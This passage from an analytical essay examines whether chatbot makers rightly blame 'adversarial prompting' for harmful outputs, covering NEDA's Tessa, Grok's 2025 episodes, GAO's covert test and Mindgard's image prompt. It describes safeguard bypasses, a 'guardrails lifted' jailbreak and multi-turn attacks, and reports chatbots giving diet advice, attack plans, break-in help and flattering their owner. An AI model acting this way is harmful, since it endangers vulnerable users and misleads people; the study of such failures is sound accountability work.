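A company's changes are stronger evidence when they come before the failure, as happened with Tessa, a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. University researchers had designed Tessa to choose from prewritten replies, and a company called Cass ran it.

In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa, "How do you support folks with eating disorders?" The answer included resources for "healthy eating habits". When Maxwell asked for more details, Tessa soon recommended losing one to two pounds a week and keeping a deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories a day, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) reported that Alexis Conason, a psychologist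 who tried Tessa after seeing Maxwell's account, received the same weight-loss target. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May.

NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told HuffPost that Tessa had been "attacked and somehow was able to go off the pre-approved programmed responses" (*The National Eating Disorders Association Disabled Its Chatbot*, 2023). She was relying on Cass, whose chief executive, Michiel Rauws, mentioned "bad actors trying to trick Tessa". Rauws also thanked people who had tested Tessa out of concern, so he wasn't accusing every tester. In VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023), Thompson said that traffic had risen by 600% and that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages were a problem.

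These numbers don't prove there was an attack. The Journal linked the surge in interest to news reports that NEDA was replacing its telephone helpline with Tessa, which would have brought in many curious and worried people. The 0.1% is about 25 of the 25,000 messages the Journal describes as "exchanged", a total that probably includes what users wrote. If so, those 25 were a larger share of Tessa's own replies. Thompson herself told HuffPost that even 0.1% was unacceptable.

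Maxwell was a critic of NEDA who set out to test the chatbot, and the exchange lasted 35 minutes. That makes her an unusual user, but her opening question was among the most ordinary an eating-disorder charity could get. Conason got a similar result, which makes it less likely that the chatbot's answer to Maxwell was a fluke.

The most important evidence is a change to Cass's software. Rauws told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public, that a "systems upgrade" in 2022 had added a feature that could generate new answers. He said NEDA's contract covered the change, but Thompson said that nobody had told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. Users can trick a chatbot that has only prewritten replies into giving the wrong one, but they can't make it compose a new one. If the diet advice was newly generated, the upgrade made it possible, whatever anyone typed. Rauws hadn't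 established this when users were first blamed. TheWrap quoted him as saying that Cass was "still trying to determine how a closed system allowed" the content.

The upgrade may not explain every failure. In October 2022 the head of another eating-disorder charity complained that Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with "healthy" ones. Rauws said this text was prewritten, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead the original research team, denied that her team wrote it. Rauws also said that earlier in 2023 the new feature had given an answer outside NEDA's guidelines. By his account, Cass knew before Maxwell's test that the feature could go wrong without an influx of bad actors.

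### The same explanation again

Critics are starting to see manipulation as an excuse because it has been offered repeatedly to explain Grok's scandals. By January 2026, Musk had already blamed it, at least in part, for Grok's Hitler posts in July and its flattery of him in November. Fortune (2026) quoted Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, as saying of the sexualised pictures, "This is not the first time that Grok is generating such output."

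People attack popular chatbots all the time, so adversarial prompting could explain more than one harmful incident. Companies don't always blame it, though. xAI blamed its own instructions for much of Grok's harmful output in May and July 2025, and OpenAI blamed its own update for GPT-4o's flattery that April.

Repetition makes a company's explanation less informative. Suppose a company blames manipulation after nine out of ten incidents, whether or not manipulation caused them. We then learn nothing about the latest incident from hearing the explanation again, so we can't conclude from the repetition that the explanation is false.

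Earlier warnings are more damaging to Musk's suggestion that the results were "unexpected". In August 2025, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, and other groups signed a letter warning that xAI was close to unleashing a flood of nonconsensual deepfakes. The project's director, Tyler Johnston, told Reuters that they had called xAI's image generation "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be weaponised". EU law also required X to assess its service's risks, but Vergnolle found that none of its three annual reports assessed Grok. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites a Washington Post story, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If so, very few people at xAI were working on such risks in the months before it released image editing in December.

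## What makes a prompt adversarial

People on both sides of these disputes use the word "adversarial" without saying what makes a prompt deserve it. The definition doesn't settle the matter. If adversarial prompting means wording a request "so that" the chatbot produces what it would otherwise decline, those two words could refer to what the user wanted or just to what happened. In practice, people apply one of four tests:

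- intent: whether the user was trying to make the chatbot misbehave
- distance from normal use: how much the prompt differs from what ordinary users write
- effort: how many attempts, turns or tools the user needed
- safeguards: whether the chatbot or a filter refused first and the user then got round the refusal

### The Government Accountability Office's covert investigation

All four tests give the same result for the prompts behind GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report from the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. In spring 2026, its investigators secretly tried to get attack plans from the four most used chatbots: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. They randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about a mass-casualty bomb and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. The report doesn't identify which chatbot produced which plan. According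 to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators tried each chatbot only once, so the results couldn't be used to rank the companies.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with prewritten prompts from government, nonprofit and academic sources, which failed on all four chatbots, and then improvised. Every chatbot's safeguards activated at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them every time with what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques", which it didn't publish. They had intended to give up after 24 working hours without a result, but each chatbot produced a plan in less than 12 hours.

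GAO called the information viable if somebody "would likely be able to carry out plans made with" it. Its investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a director at an association of electric companies, and located some of the materials the chatbots had suggested. They didn't build anything. One plan named a convention centre on a date when it had no event. According to the online summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information wasn't new, but the chatbots put it together in hours rather than weeks or months.

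A company could fairly say that adversarial prompting produced these outputs. The investigators wanted the plans, spent hours on each one, and got around the safeguards that their requests triggered. Few ordinary users ask for anything similar. But the techniques were common, so the company would have more trouble saying that the prompting was a surprise.

In its letter to GAO, which Brinsa quotes, Anthropic conceded that somebody persistent enough can sometimes obtain harmful material by lying about why they want it. It also disputed the comparison between the models, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). SpaceXAI, as Grok's maker xAI is now called, pointed out in its letter that the Grok output came from paid American accounts, for which it has "unique moderation policies". Brinsa says that SpaceXAI treats such accounts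 as lower risk. If this means lighter checks, the company's policy may also have helped the investigators. All four companies said they had improved their safeguards since the spring.

### Where the tests disagree

Few disputed cases are as clear as this one. Here is how the tests might apply to four typical users.

| User | Wants a bad answer? | Far from normal use? | Much effort? | Gets round a refusal? |
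|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist posing as a child | Yes | Not if real children write the same things | Usually little | Sometimes |
| Distressed person in a months-long conversation | No | Only in length | Yes, without meaning to | Perhaps many times |
| Joker asking a leading question | Yes, for a laugh | No | No | No |
| Researcher making thousands of attempts | Yes | Usually | Yes, in total | Often |

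The journalist is an adversary by intent, which matters when we judge the journalist. But a chatbot computes its answer from the text it receives, so intent can explain an output only through what it led the user to write. A real 13-year-old who typed the same words in the same circumstances would have the same chance of getting the same answer. Meta's complaint about The Wall Street Journal's testing therefore depended on how teenagers really behave, not on what the reporters hoped to find.

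Effort is most misleading as a sign of adversarial intent when the user is distressed. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for months may have sent more messages than most attackers do, and safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The chatbot may have suggested a helpline many times before it stopped. If we count only turns and refusals, this person looks like a very determined attacker, even though they never tried to make the chatbot fail.

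Finding a harmful prompt can also take far more effort than using it. Franco's automated campaign against the Claude models took days, yet many of its successful attacks worked at the first step. Once someone has found a prompt that works, anybody can copy it in seconds. A company that calls a prompt laborious should say whether it means finding the prompt or using it.

The safeguard test gives the best evidence that the user made a difference, because the refusal shows how the chatbot responded to an earlier version of the request. But the result depends on how good the safeguards are. Most of Grok's bikini pictures came from plain requests that no safeguard stopped, so on this test the people who made them weren't jailbreaking. Yet if an oversensitive filter blocks a harmless cat name and the owner rewords the question, the owner has got round a safeguard and would count as jailbreaking.

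### From a plain question to a machine-built attack

A more useful approach than a yes-or-no label is to arrange prompts by how much the user contributes to the result.

The least adversarial prompt is a plain question, such as Sharon Maxwell's to Tessa about how it supports people with eating disorders. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who create or use red-teaming prompts. One of them gave the example of a question about whether using a mobile phone for a long time would affect the user's eyesight. The answer in English was that it would inevitably ruin the user's eyesight, and it added sarcastically that going blind now would save trouble later. The answer in Chinese dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. When a plain question gets a harmful answer, a company can blame manipulation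 only if someone other than the user planted the material behind it, as with Grok 4 and the MechaHitler meme.

A leading question, which suggests the answer the user would like, is slightly more adversarial. Grok's flattery of Musk in November 2025 may have been a response to leading questions, although Engadget thought the users' questions looked straightforward. A company that blames a leading question should show that a neutral version gets a sensible answer. Even then, the defence is only partial, because sincere people ask leading questions all the time, often without noticing, and a chatbot that agrees with whatever they imply is sycophantic.

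Some harmful outputs come from role-play, as when Meta's chatbots acted out sexual scenes with testers posing as minors. Whether role-play counts as a trick depends largely on what the company offers. If it advertises characters to talk to, a user who starts a scene is using the product as intended. Manipulation is a better explanation when a user uses a story to disguise a request that the chatbot would refuse if asked plainly, especially if the output is dangerous outside the story, like a working recipe for explosives rather than a villain's speech.

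Long pressure is the level above role-play. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed someone who had studied attacks that hide their purpose over many turns. This person said that a model may refuse a dangerous request made outright but answer it at the end of such a conversation. GAO's investigation is a real example. A distressed person's months-long conversation belongs at the same level by length, but it supports the opposite conclusion about the product. To tell the two apart, a company would need to check the whole conversation for signs that the user was steering, such as reworded requests after each refusal or a cover story that keeps changing.

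Attacks that software writes are at the top. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested an established one, in which a program searches for text that makes a model more likely to comply. They tried it with 520 harmful requests on two small, older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. One of the researchers judged the results, and by that count it succeeded on 4.2% and 5.0% of the requests. Nobody types such a prompt by accident, so the manipulation explanation is strongest here. But as with Franco's attacks, the company can run the same software before release.

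A more sophisticated prompt isn't necessarily more effective. GAO's investigators got plans from all four leading chatbots by improvising, whereas the machine-built attack failed on about 95% of requests to two much weaker models. The comparison is rough, because the investigators had hours with each chatbot and the machine-built attack was scored on a single answer to each request. Still, a company can't assume that its users would need a sophisticated prompt to get harmful outputs.

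### The Mindgard prompt

In June 2026 the British security firm Mindgard announced that ChatGPT had produced gruesome and sexualised images in response to a prompt that did not ask for them. The BBC looked into the finding. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images* reports that the firm's founder, Peter Garraghan, also a professor of computing at Lancaster University, described the prompt as perfectly innocent-looking. TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) reports that the discovery showed people could manipulate ChatGPT, and that the researchers had bypassed its restrictions.

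Both descriptions are partly right. The researchers had slightly altered a popular prompt that people used for jokes. Mindgard writes on its website that the original already produced creepy images and that changing a word or two made them far worse. It says it didn't request the subject matter, "only that the guardrails had been lifted". The prompt was less innocent than Garraghan's description suggests, because saying the guardrails have been lifted is an attempt to get past them, whatever the user expects to see.

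This prompt is adversarial by some of the four tests but not by others. The researchers were looking for a failure, as their job requires. But their wording was very close to a prompt people were already typing for fun, and using it on ChatGPT doesn't seem to have taken much effort. It may take more on Grok. *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (Axios, 2026) reports that Mindgard said the prompt worked there too, but that Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried it. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

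The safeguard test is especially hard to apply here. Malwarebytes, another security company, points out that OpenAI's documentation describes separate checks on image requests and finished images, and that none of them stopped this prompt. The researchers therefore had no refusal to get around. But OpenAI's rules forbid most images of this kind. If ChatGPT would have refused a plain request for them, the prompt was a jailbreak even though it triggered no safeguard.

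OpenAI doesn't appear to have disputed the label. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) reports that the company investigated and added safeguards against such prompts, and that the researchers then said they had found ways round those too. Mindgard makes money by finding such flaws, so it has an interest in making them sound alarming. Even so, the best description is probably a jailbreak that ordinary people could have stumbled on. OpenAI could reasonably call the prompt adversarial, but not far-fetched, because someone sharing a joke prompt could have changed a word or two and got an image of a mutilated body without wanting one.

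### Experts disagree too

Professional testers have similar trouble with these labels. Some of the testers Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed didn't know whether to call a prompt adversarial if it worked on one model and failed on another, or worked once and then never again. Others got answers that began with a refusal but then gave the harmful material. Two weren't sure whether printing the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song counted as a successful attack, since that depended on copyright law. Another, who was working abroad, struggled with prompts about smoking cannabis because the law was different at home.

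Twenty of the 22 testers treated red-teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts for ones that work, and the other two treated it as recognising bad content, such as hate speech. Nineteen concentrated on single prompts rather than conversations, so most weren't looking at sustained pressure. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that red-teaming inherited the idea that threats come from hostile people from the military and computer security, and that this idea draws attention away from harm to everyday users. Fifteen of the testers were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so testers inside the big AI companies may see things differently.

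Experts also disagree about whether the same answer is harmful. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the rest relied on earlier work or left the decision to the grading software. To see how much this matters, Wan and colleagues gave the 1,040 answers from their machine-built attack to eight automated graders that such papers use. All eight classified 918 answers as failed attacks and ten as successes. They split on the other 112, which included most of the answers that the human judge had labelled harmful (39 of 48).

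The choice of grader could change which model looked safer. By one grader's scores, the attack succeeded on 4.4% of requests to Llama 2 and 1.9% of those to Llama 3. By another's, the figures were 3.5% and 7.7%. The human judge found little difference between the models.

Part of this was error. OpenAI's moderation tool, one of the eight, flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Part also came from different definitions of harm. Some graders count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, while others count only text that could plausibly hurt someone. Llama 3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two graders flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody. The human judgments aren't a perfect standard either, because they came from one person, who couldn't always check whether a claim was true.

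The dispute over GAO's findings reflects the same disagreement. Brinsa reports that OpenAI told GAO it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and that only three fell short of its current policy. GAO looked at what its investigators had at the end of the conversation and found a viable plan for an attack. Both can be right, because a plan can consist mostly of answers that would be harmless on their own, and three bad ones may be enough to complete it.

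## Whether the user's words or the company's change caused the output

Even when a prompt was adversarial, it may not have caused the harmful output, because the chatbot might have given the same answer to a polite question. Finding the cause requires changing one thing at a time and counting the results. The main tool is a replay test, in which testers run the same prompt many times on different versions of the system to see what changes the output.

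### How to trace an output to its cause

Before starting, the investigator should write down what will count as a harmful answer, since even expert graders disagree about that. The work then goes in this order:

1. Save the whole conversation, including earlier turns, the surrounding thread, any images, the pages the chatbot retrieved, the account's settings and the time. This rules out fakes, and it exposes replies that a user simply dictated, as with many of Tay's tweets.
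2. Repeat the prompt many times in fresh sessions with memory switched off. If the output keeps coming back, it wasn't a fluke and didn't depend on one user's stored profile. If it comes back only when the investigator restores the original thread, the earlier turns mattered.
3. Reword the prompt neutrally. If a plain version gets the same output about as often, the user's phrasing didn't cause it.
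4. Swap the name or topic. If the output changes when a different name goes into the same sentence, the form of the question can't be the whole cause.
5. Run both wordings on the previous version. If the old version gives the output just as often, the update didn't cause it. If the old version never gives it, the wording wasn't enough on its own.
6. Run the new model with the old system prompt. If the output persists, the new instructions weren't necessary. If it disappears, retraining alone didn't cause it, and engineers can remove the new lines one at a time to see which of them matter, a method called ablation.
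7. Compare the public product with the bare model, without the company's instructions or search tools. If both give the output, the surrounding software isn't needed to explain it. A small gap means little, because Wang and colleagues found differences between chat windows and APIs that they couldn't explain.
8. Put the same prompt to other companies' chatbots. If they answer sensibly, the maker can't claim that any chatbot would have done the same. This doesn't identify the fault, though, because the rivals may have fixed an identical weakness long ago.

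Anyone with an account can do most of this, but usually not the comparisons with the previous version and the old system prompt, which bear most directly on whether an update was to blame. Companies often withdraw old models, sometimes without telling users, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out.

### An invented example

Suppose a company updates its chatbot, and soon afterwards a screenshot circulates in which the chatbot praises Mussolini. The user had typed "Stop being politically correct and admit that Mussolini was a great leader." An investigator tests that loaded prompt and a plain one, "Was Mussolini a good leader?" She runs each prompt 100 times on the old version and 100 times on the new one, and counts the answers that praise Mussolini.

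| Case one | Plain wording | Loaded wording |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0 | 6 |
| New version | 41 | 58 |

These results point to the update. On the plain question, the count went from 0 to 41, and nobody had manipulated anything. On the loaded prompt, the old version gave 6 such answers and the new one 58, so the update accounts for about 52 of the 58, or 90%. The wording contributed too. On the new version the plain question produced 41, so the loaded wording accounts for about 17 of the 58, or 29%. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because some answers needed both the update and the wording. (The calculation assumes that the update only added such answers and didn't also prevent some.)

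The same test could have come out very differently:

| Case two | Plain wording | Loaded wording |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0 | 52 |
| New version | 1 | 55 |

The user's wording accounted for nearly all of the difference in output here. Both versions praised Mussolini about half the time when given the loaded prompt and almost never when asked the plain question. The rise from 52 to 55 with the loaded prompt is well within chance, because with 100 runs each, two identical versions would often differ by several points and occasionally by as many as 14.

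In case two, the company could truthfully say that its update hadn't caused the output in the screenshot. But the old version had the same weakness for as long as it was public, and a test that only checked whether the new version was worse would have missed it. Whether the weakness is excusable depends largely on how many ordinary people talk to chatbots that way, which these counts don't measure.

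An outsider without access to the old version may be unable to tell whether an update caused a harmful output or the fault was already there. An update attracts publicity, so more people try the chatbot, and one of them may find a fault that has existed for a year. Timing alone is therefore weak evidence that the update caused the output, but it is a reason to compare the old and new versions.

Even with 400 runs, a result of 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which on a busy service could mean thousands of bad answers. If the update changed the model, the system prompt and the filters together, the four counts can't show which of those changes caused the output.

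### May 2025: "white genocide"

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions and posts on X. Platformer quotes Wired's examples, which include questions about HBO Max's name change and Medicaid cuts. Grok also raised the subject when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* reports that it did the same when people tagged it under a video of a cat drinking water or asked it about SpongeBob SquarePants.

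The public had unintentionally carried out the topic swap. The prompts had almost nothing in common except that they were sent to Grok on X, so no user's wording can explain why the answers all turned to South African politics. Retrieved posts are also an unlikely explanation, because a search for material about a cat drinking wouldn't keep returning posts on that subject.

The next day, xAI announced that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt of Grok's reply bot at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI said that whoever made the edit had bypassed its review process. It is easy to believe that an instruction caused the replies, because the admission embarrassed xAI and fits the pattern of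 the replies. The claim that the change was unauthorized calls for more caution, because it shifts the blame from the company to an employee it didn't name.

xAI had given a similar explanation three months earlier. In February, Fortune (2025) reported, an instruction told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who hadn't asked anyone for confirmation. Who approved an instruction matters a great deal for judging the company. It makes no difference to whether users caused the output, because in neither month did a user write the instruction.

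The exact text of the May instruction is less certain. Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it said was the new wording, but Platformer warned that chatbots make such things up. In a second incident that month, Grok questioned the accepted history of the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested that this might have been a side effect of an instruction to doubt "mainstream narratives", but it relied on Grok's own account of that instruction. xAI could have found out whether the modification was responsible by running the Holocaust question with and without it.

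### July 2025: praise of Hitler

The Hitler posts are harder to attribute because xAI changed Grok's instructions twice in about two days and many of the users were trying to provoke it. The dates below come from xAI's own account, *Update on where has @grok been*, and from *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report that used the public log of Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

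| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 July | xAI adds a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that are well substantiated |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. | A code change adds a set of old instructions to the X bot |
| 8 July, morning | xAI notices the offensive posts and starts investigating |
| 8 July, about 3:13 p.m. | xAI switches the bot off |
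| 8 July, night | xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line |
| 9 July | Musk says Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" |
| 11–12 July, overnight | xAI publishes its explanation |

xAI called the code change the root cause. The change was live for 16 hours and added eleven instructions that the company had meant to retire. By ablation, xAI narrowed the problem to three of them. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the "tone, context and language" of the post it was answering, and the last to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. Together, xAI said, they led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its other rules and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread. The company then deleted the instructions and simulated the threads that had set Grok off, to confirm that the problem was gone.

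This is close to the procedure above, and it is the best evidence in any of the three episodes. xAI also said that the language model wasn't the cause and that its other Grok services weren't affected, as we would expect if the fault lay in instructions that only the X bot received. But xAI didn't say how often Grok praised Hitler with the three lines, without them, or on the version of 6 July, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the lines explain nearly all of the posts or only the worst of them.

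Musk's explanation and xAI's can be reconciled. Grok may well have been too compliant, but the company had also told it to match users' tone. The case of Will Stancil, a lawyer and political commentator in Minnesota, shows how the two causes combine. A user asked Grok how to break into Stancil's house, and Grok listed tools and estimated when he would be asleep. The user chose the victim and the crime, and Grok was very unlikely to have raised either unasked. If Grok refused the same request on 6 July, the instructions explain why it answered on 8 July.

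Some posts don't fit the explanation that users led the chatbot astray. The historian Angus Johnston, in remarks reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, called the explanations from Musk and xAI "easily falsified". He cited a widely shared antisemitic reply in a thread where nobody had previously posted anything bigoted and several users argued with Grok afterwards. CBS News reported that Grok wrote that it had misidentified a woman it called Cindy Steinberg, then made more antisemitic remarks about her, sometimes in the same conversation.

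Johnston's example is strong evidence that Grok was neither manipulated nor merely echoing the thread. It doesn't refute everything xAI wrote, because an instruction not to fear giving offence could lead to offensive replies in a polite thread too.

A more serious doubt concerns the "politically incorrect" line of 6 July, which xAI removed on the day of the scandal but didn't list among the causes. Prompt changes in this period did affect Grok's politics. The Decoder describes a test in which the New York Times put the same questions to Grok before and after several of them. With the 6 July line in place, Grok attributed more violent incidents since 2016 to the left, although in June it had told a user that right-wing violence was more frequent and deadly. By 11 July, more than half of its answers had moved to the right. This was a replay test by outsiders, but it measured political slant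 rather than praise for Hitler.

A user also asked Grok whether a "particular group" ran Hollywood and injected "subversive themes", and Grok answered that Jewish executives dominated the major studios. Ha appears to have reported this reply in *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'* before the faulty code that xAI blamed went live on the night of 7 July. If so, that code can't have caused the reply. But the question was leading, so the reply isn't clear evidence that the 6 July line was responsible either.

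Two things favour xAI's account. First, one of the eleven instructions told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", and Saeedy found those words in the prompt that xAI had published on 16 May. So at least some of the text was old, although Willison couldn't find one of the three blamed lines in the published history. Second, The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI soon restored a version of the "politically incorrect" line that asked for empirical evidence. No outbreak on the scale of 8 July followed, but that is weaker evidence than it sounds, because xAI had meanwhile promised to block hate speech before Grok posted it.

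The dispute over which instruction caused the harmful posts is mostly about which of two changes by xAI was responsible. X also had plenty of trolls in the week before 7 July, and nothing suggests that they became much better at eliciting harmful posts overnight. The sudden jump in Nazi content must therefore have had a cause on xAI's side, even though users steered many individual posts.

### November 2025: praise of Musk

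Musk's claim about "adversarial prompting" was about the November episode, and xAI published no investigation of that episode. Outsiders did enough informal testing to judge part of the claim.

Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet jokes, traces the episode to 18 November in its entry *Grok 4.1 Glazing Elon Musk* ("glazing" is slang for excessive flattery). A user asked Grok to describe Musk's physique, his mind and his relationship with his children. Grok praised his physique as "lean and wiry" and rated his mind "genius level". The next day, somebody asked whether Musk or the basketball player LeBron James was fitter. Grok credited James with raw athleticism but rated Musk higher on "holistic fitness". Both questions are plain. "Fit" can mean several things, but the wording of the second question doesn't suggest which man the user wanted Grok to name.

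Later users tried to make Grok look ridiculous. PC Gamer's *Grok AI temporarily so sycophantic it claims Elon Musk is the best* reports that once people had seen the flattery, they asked how Musk would do at drinking urine and various sexual acts. Musk could fairly call those prompts adversarial, but they explain only why the contests were disgusting, not why Grok kept naming him the winner.

TechCrunch's *Grok says Elon Musk is better than basically everyone, except Shohei Ohtani* (2025) provides the most useful evidence. Its reporter changed the names in the question but kept its form much the same.

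| Question to Grok on X | Grok's choice |
|---|---|
| Kyle Schwarber (a leading baseball hitter) or Musk to bat at a decisive moment? | Musk |
| Schwarber or Mark Zuckerberg? | Schwarber |
| Schwarber, Musk or the baseball star Shohei Ohtani? | Ohtani |
| Musk or the models Naomi Campbell and Tyra Banks for a fashion show? | Musk |

The reporter repeated the batting question with at least seven other players, and Grok picked Musk every time, so the first answer was not a fluke. Grok justified choosing Musk over Schwarber with jokes about hacking the bat and launching a Starship rocket as a distraction, but it gave a sensible answer when asked about Zuckerberg, another technology billionaire. This suggests that playfulness alone does not explain why it chose Musk. VentureBeat (2025) also reported that Grok was often far more critical when users put Bill Gates's name into otherwise identical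 prompts. The bias had limits, since Grok said that Simone Biles would beat Musk at gymnastics and that Beyoncé was the better singer.

Other chatbots did not favor Musk when asked such questions. Particle.news' *Grok's Founder‑Flattering Answers Lead to Deletions and System‑Prompt Change* reports that Gemini called James clearly fitter than Musk, Claude predicted that the boxer Mike Tyson would knock Musk out quickly, and ChatGPT picked the quarterback Peyton Manning over Musk in an American football draft.

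So the questions weren't tricks, and something about Grok made it favour Musk, though it is much less clear what. The obvious candidate is Grok 4.1, which xAI released on 17 November, the day before the first viral reply, but its published sycophancy scores don't explain the preference. *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives a sycophancy rate of 7% for Grok 4 and 19% or 23% for Grok 4.1, depending on whether the model reasons before it answers. Those figures measure how often the model agrees when a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, such as nitrogen as an element in baking soda. TechCrunch's questions offered no opinion to agree with, and a general eagerness to please users wouldn't make Grok prefer Musk to Schwarber but not Zuckerberg.

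Two other facts count against blaming the new model alone. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), preliminary builds answered a growing share of real requests on X and elsewhere between 1 and 14 November. If the model had learned to worship Musk in training, users might have noticed sooner, although xAI could have changed the model before the final release. For The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* (2025), a reporter asked the private Grok chatbot to compare Musk and James, and it replied that James had a "significantly better physique". That suggests a cause specific to the X bot, such as its instructions or the posts it retrieved, but it is only one reply.

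The published system prompt doesn't show whether the user's words or xAI's change caused the flattery. The Verge found that xAI had updated the prompt three days earlier, adding an instruction not to base answers on beliefs stated by Musk, xAI or Grok's own past posts, but nothing in the prompt clearly explained the flattery. Particle.news presents a very similar edit as part of xAI's response to the scandal. If The Verge's date is right and xAI made only one such edit, the instruction was already there when the praise began and failed to prevent it.

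Many critics assumed that Musk had ordered the praise. 404 Media wrote that xAI had "seemingly" reprogrammed Grok, and PC Gamer thought it extremely likely that Musk had taken steps to get the praise, but neither offered proof. Grok's behaviour in July suggests a less deliberate cause. According to Willison (2025), xAI said that Grok 4, when asked for an opinion, reasoned that it had none and searched for what Musk or xAI had said. The Decoder noted that Grok 4's official prompt contained no instruction to do so. A bot with that habit, searching a site full of Musk's admirers, might produce absurd praise without anyone having asked for it. This is also a guess, but it doesn't support Musk's explanation either, because the company would be responsible for the search tool and the habit.

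X then deleted many of the replies, and within hours Grok was giving different answers. When Engadget sent xAI questions, including one about the deletions, it got the reply "Legacy Media Lies". To support Musk's explanation, xAI would have to publish the adversarial prompts that came before the first plain questions and show how they affected the answers to other users. Failing that, it could run TechCrunch's questions on the versions of Grok from before and after 17 November and publish the counts. xAI had taken only days to investigate the July posts in much more detail.

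### What outsiders can still establish

Replies disappeared in all three episodes. Deleting a reply can remove the context that would show who introduced an idea, and the surviving screenshots are an even more selective sample than usual. Archiving the whole thread immediately would preserve that context for anyone who wants to test a reply later.

Unannounced changes are just as troublesome, because after one, failing to reproduce an output is almost no evidence that the chatbot never produced it. Somebody who asked Grok about James late on 20 November and got a sensible answer may have tested only the repaired version. Such quick repairs are common. Platformer cites the writer Drew Breunig, who read Claude's 17,000-word system prompt and found many "hotfixes", short passages that Anthropic had added after release to deal with problems.

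Publishing system prompts helps only if the published text matches what the chatbot receives. xAI began publishing Grok's after the May incident, but two months later the old instructions reached the live bot. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison recommended that xAI update the public copy automatically because its manual process was inadequate. Even an exact copy would leave out search results, stored memory and filters.

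Random variation mostly weakens conclusions that rest on one or two replies, such as The Verge's comparison with the private chatbot. Even if that chatbot picked Musk half the time, a single test could easily have produced a sensible answer.

Some conclusions still hold. If a genuine transcript shows a harmful answer to a plain question, the user didn't need to manipulate the chatbot to get it, however the previous version would have answered. When many unrelated questions get the same strange answer, as in May, the cause must be something the conversations shared, not something individual users supplied. And when changing only a name reverses the answer, the system treats that name differently, even if outsiders can't tell whether the training, the instructions or the search results are responsible.

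Claims about motive have much weaker support. Public evidence can't show that Musk asked for the flattery in November, or that a rogue employee acted alone in May. It also can't show what share of July's posts the three instructions caused, because that would require counts from the old version, which are missing.

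## How often harmful outputs arise in ordinary use

A replay test can show what caused an output, but not how many people got it. The most direct evidence of that is in the company's conversation logs, which record what people typed and what the chatbot answered. Other evidence is less direct because people choose which screenshots to post, and testers have to guess what users write. A random sample of logs includes ordinary conversations as well as harmful ones, so it can give a base rate, the share of all conversations or responses that contain a given kind of output.

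The rate of harmful outputs doesn't show how many people were affected or how badly. If a chatbot holds 500 million conversations a day and one in a million goes wrong, the rate is only 0.0001%, but 500 conversations go wrong every day. Whether that is tolerable depends on how severe the errors are. Giving 500 people the wrong release date for a film is a nuisance, while telling 500 people to stop taking their insulin would be a catastrophe. Companies tend to quote the rate, critics tend to quote the count or the worst single case, and all of these figures and examples can be accurate.

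### The claim that the New York Times hacked ChatGPT

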